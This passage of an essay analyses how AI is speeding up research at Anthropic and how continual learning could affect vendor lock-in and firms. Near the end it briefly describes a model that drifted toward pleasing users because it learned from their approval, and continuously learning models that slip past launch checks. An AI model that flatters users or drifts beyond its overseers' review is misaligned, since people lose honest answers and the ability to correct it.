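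Even so, this looks like the opposite of a stalled deployment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) why the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than a doubling. Their work improves the algorithms, while models also improve because the company trains them with more computing power. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so she uses a simple model in which progress on algorithms depends equally on labor and on computing for experiments:

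speed of progress = √(labor × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra suggests the real figure may be about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Measures of activity are again a poor guide to results. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Demirer and colleagues found that code changes on GitHub rose far more than finished releases, which is a reason for caution.

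The Anthropic case cannot show whether good technology or good organization produced the gains, because the company had both. Its staff used the newest models months before customers could, knew how the company had trained them, and did work where they could often test quickly whether an answer was right. When a model failed, they could change the model, the way they worked, or both. In the equation for absorptive capacity, the firm's capacity and the model's worth would both be high.

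Growth in computing power makes it harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that AI also gave Anthropic a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both speeds it up by 100%. Counting the extra computing, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. But if Anthropic bought the computing because AI had made it more useful, it is again hard to say what percentage of the acceleration came from each.

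Anthropic had trouble recognizing its own acceleration, too. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the earlier rate. METR thought it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. Outsiders had even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

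Comparing Anthropic with its customers would be more informative. Anthropic began using its Mythos model internally in February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If outside research teams sped up as much in their first months with Mythos as Anthropic did in its own, the company's special knowledge of its models would matter little. If they sped up much less, most of the difference would have to come from knowledge, computing power or the kind of work.

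### If models learned on the job

Today a developer's learning goes into the model, while a firm's learning stays with its staff, files and routines. Continual learning, which Patel considers the main ability AI systems lack, would change this. In August 2026 he published his forecasts in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, but the technology does not yet work well enough to test them. In November he brought forward his forecast for superintelligence to 2030 or sooner, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still argued that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

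Patel compares current systems to a series of students learning the saxophone, each of whom plays once and leaves notes for the next. However good the notes, no student will play well on the first attempt. He thinks many workplace skills are similar, so a model would have to store its experience in its weights to learn them. A vendor's model would then hold much of what it had learned about an insurer's claims. If, as Lambert argued in Interconnects, software can supply the model with enough context, the insurer could keep that knowledge in its own files.

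Patel also predicts that switching vendors would become expensive. He sees no cost to switching now, since he can start a software project with one company's coding agent and finish it with another's. That is true of software projects, where the files contain most of what the next agent needs, but less true of the insurer whose staff have learned one model's typical errors. Leaving a model that had learned the job would cost more still, because the firm would have to train its replacement.

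Suppose the insurer's current model saves it $20,000 a month after a year of learning. A rival's model would save $8,000 in the first month and $2,000 more each month until it also reached $20,000. Switching would lose the insurer $42,000 in savings, so its current vendor could raise the price by almost $3,500 a month for a year before switching paid off within that year. This works like a competency trap, except that the learning is in the model and the vendor collects part of the benefit.

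Patel expects firms to anticipate this and try to avoid it. Vendors might respond by charging less to firms that let the model train on their work, or by withholding their best models from firms that refuse. Large firms could be in a stronger position, because running a separate copy of a model is efficient only when it handles thousands of requests at once. A small firm might have to share a copy unless a small add-on to the common model could hold what it had learned. Chatterji and colleagues say generative AI could widen the differences between firms if larger ones adopt it earlier and integrate it better.

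If the vendor also combined what the model learned from different customers, one insurer's lessons could reach its competitors. Grünfeld's objection to the theory of absorptive capacity, that firms have less reason to do research when rivals can learn from it, would then apply to AI. An insurer that spent months correcting a model's claims letters would be training the model its rivals use, so each insurer might prefer to leave the corrections to others.

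A model that learned from use every day would have no single launch at which to test it, and Patel suggests that inspectors would have to check it monthly or quarterly. Vendors would also have a reason to release models sooner, since a model kept in-house would miss months of learning from customers. Both changes would weaken the kind of launch checks that OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update. That update went wrong partly because the model had learned from users' approval. A model that learned continuously from approval could drift in the same way, and the vendor would have no launch to block.

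A system that learned on the job would also learn a firm's habits without evaluating them. The support bot could learn the refund exceptions that employees had been granting, and its answers would match theirs. Managers might then never find out about the exceptions or decide who should get a refund.
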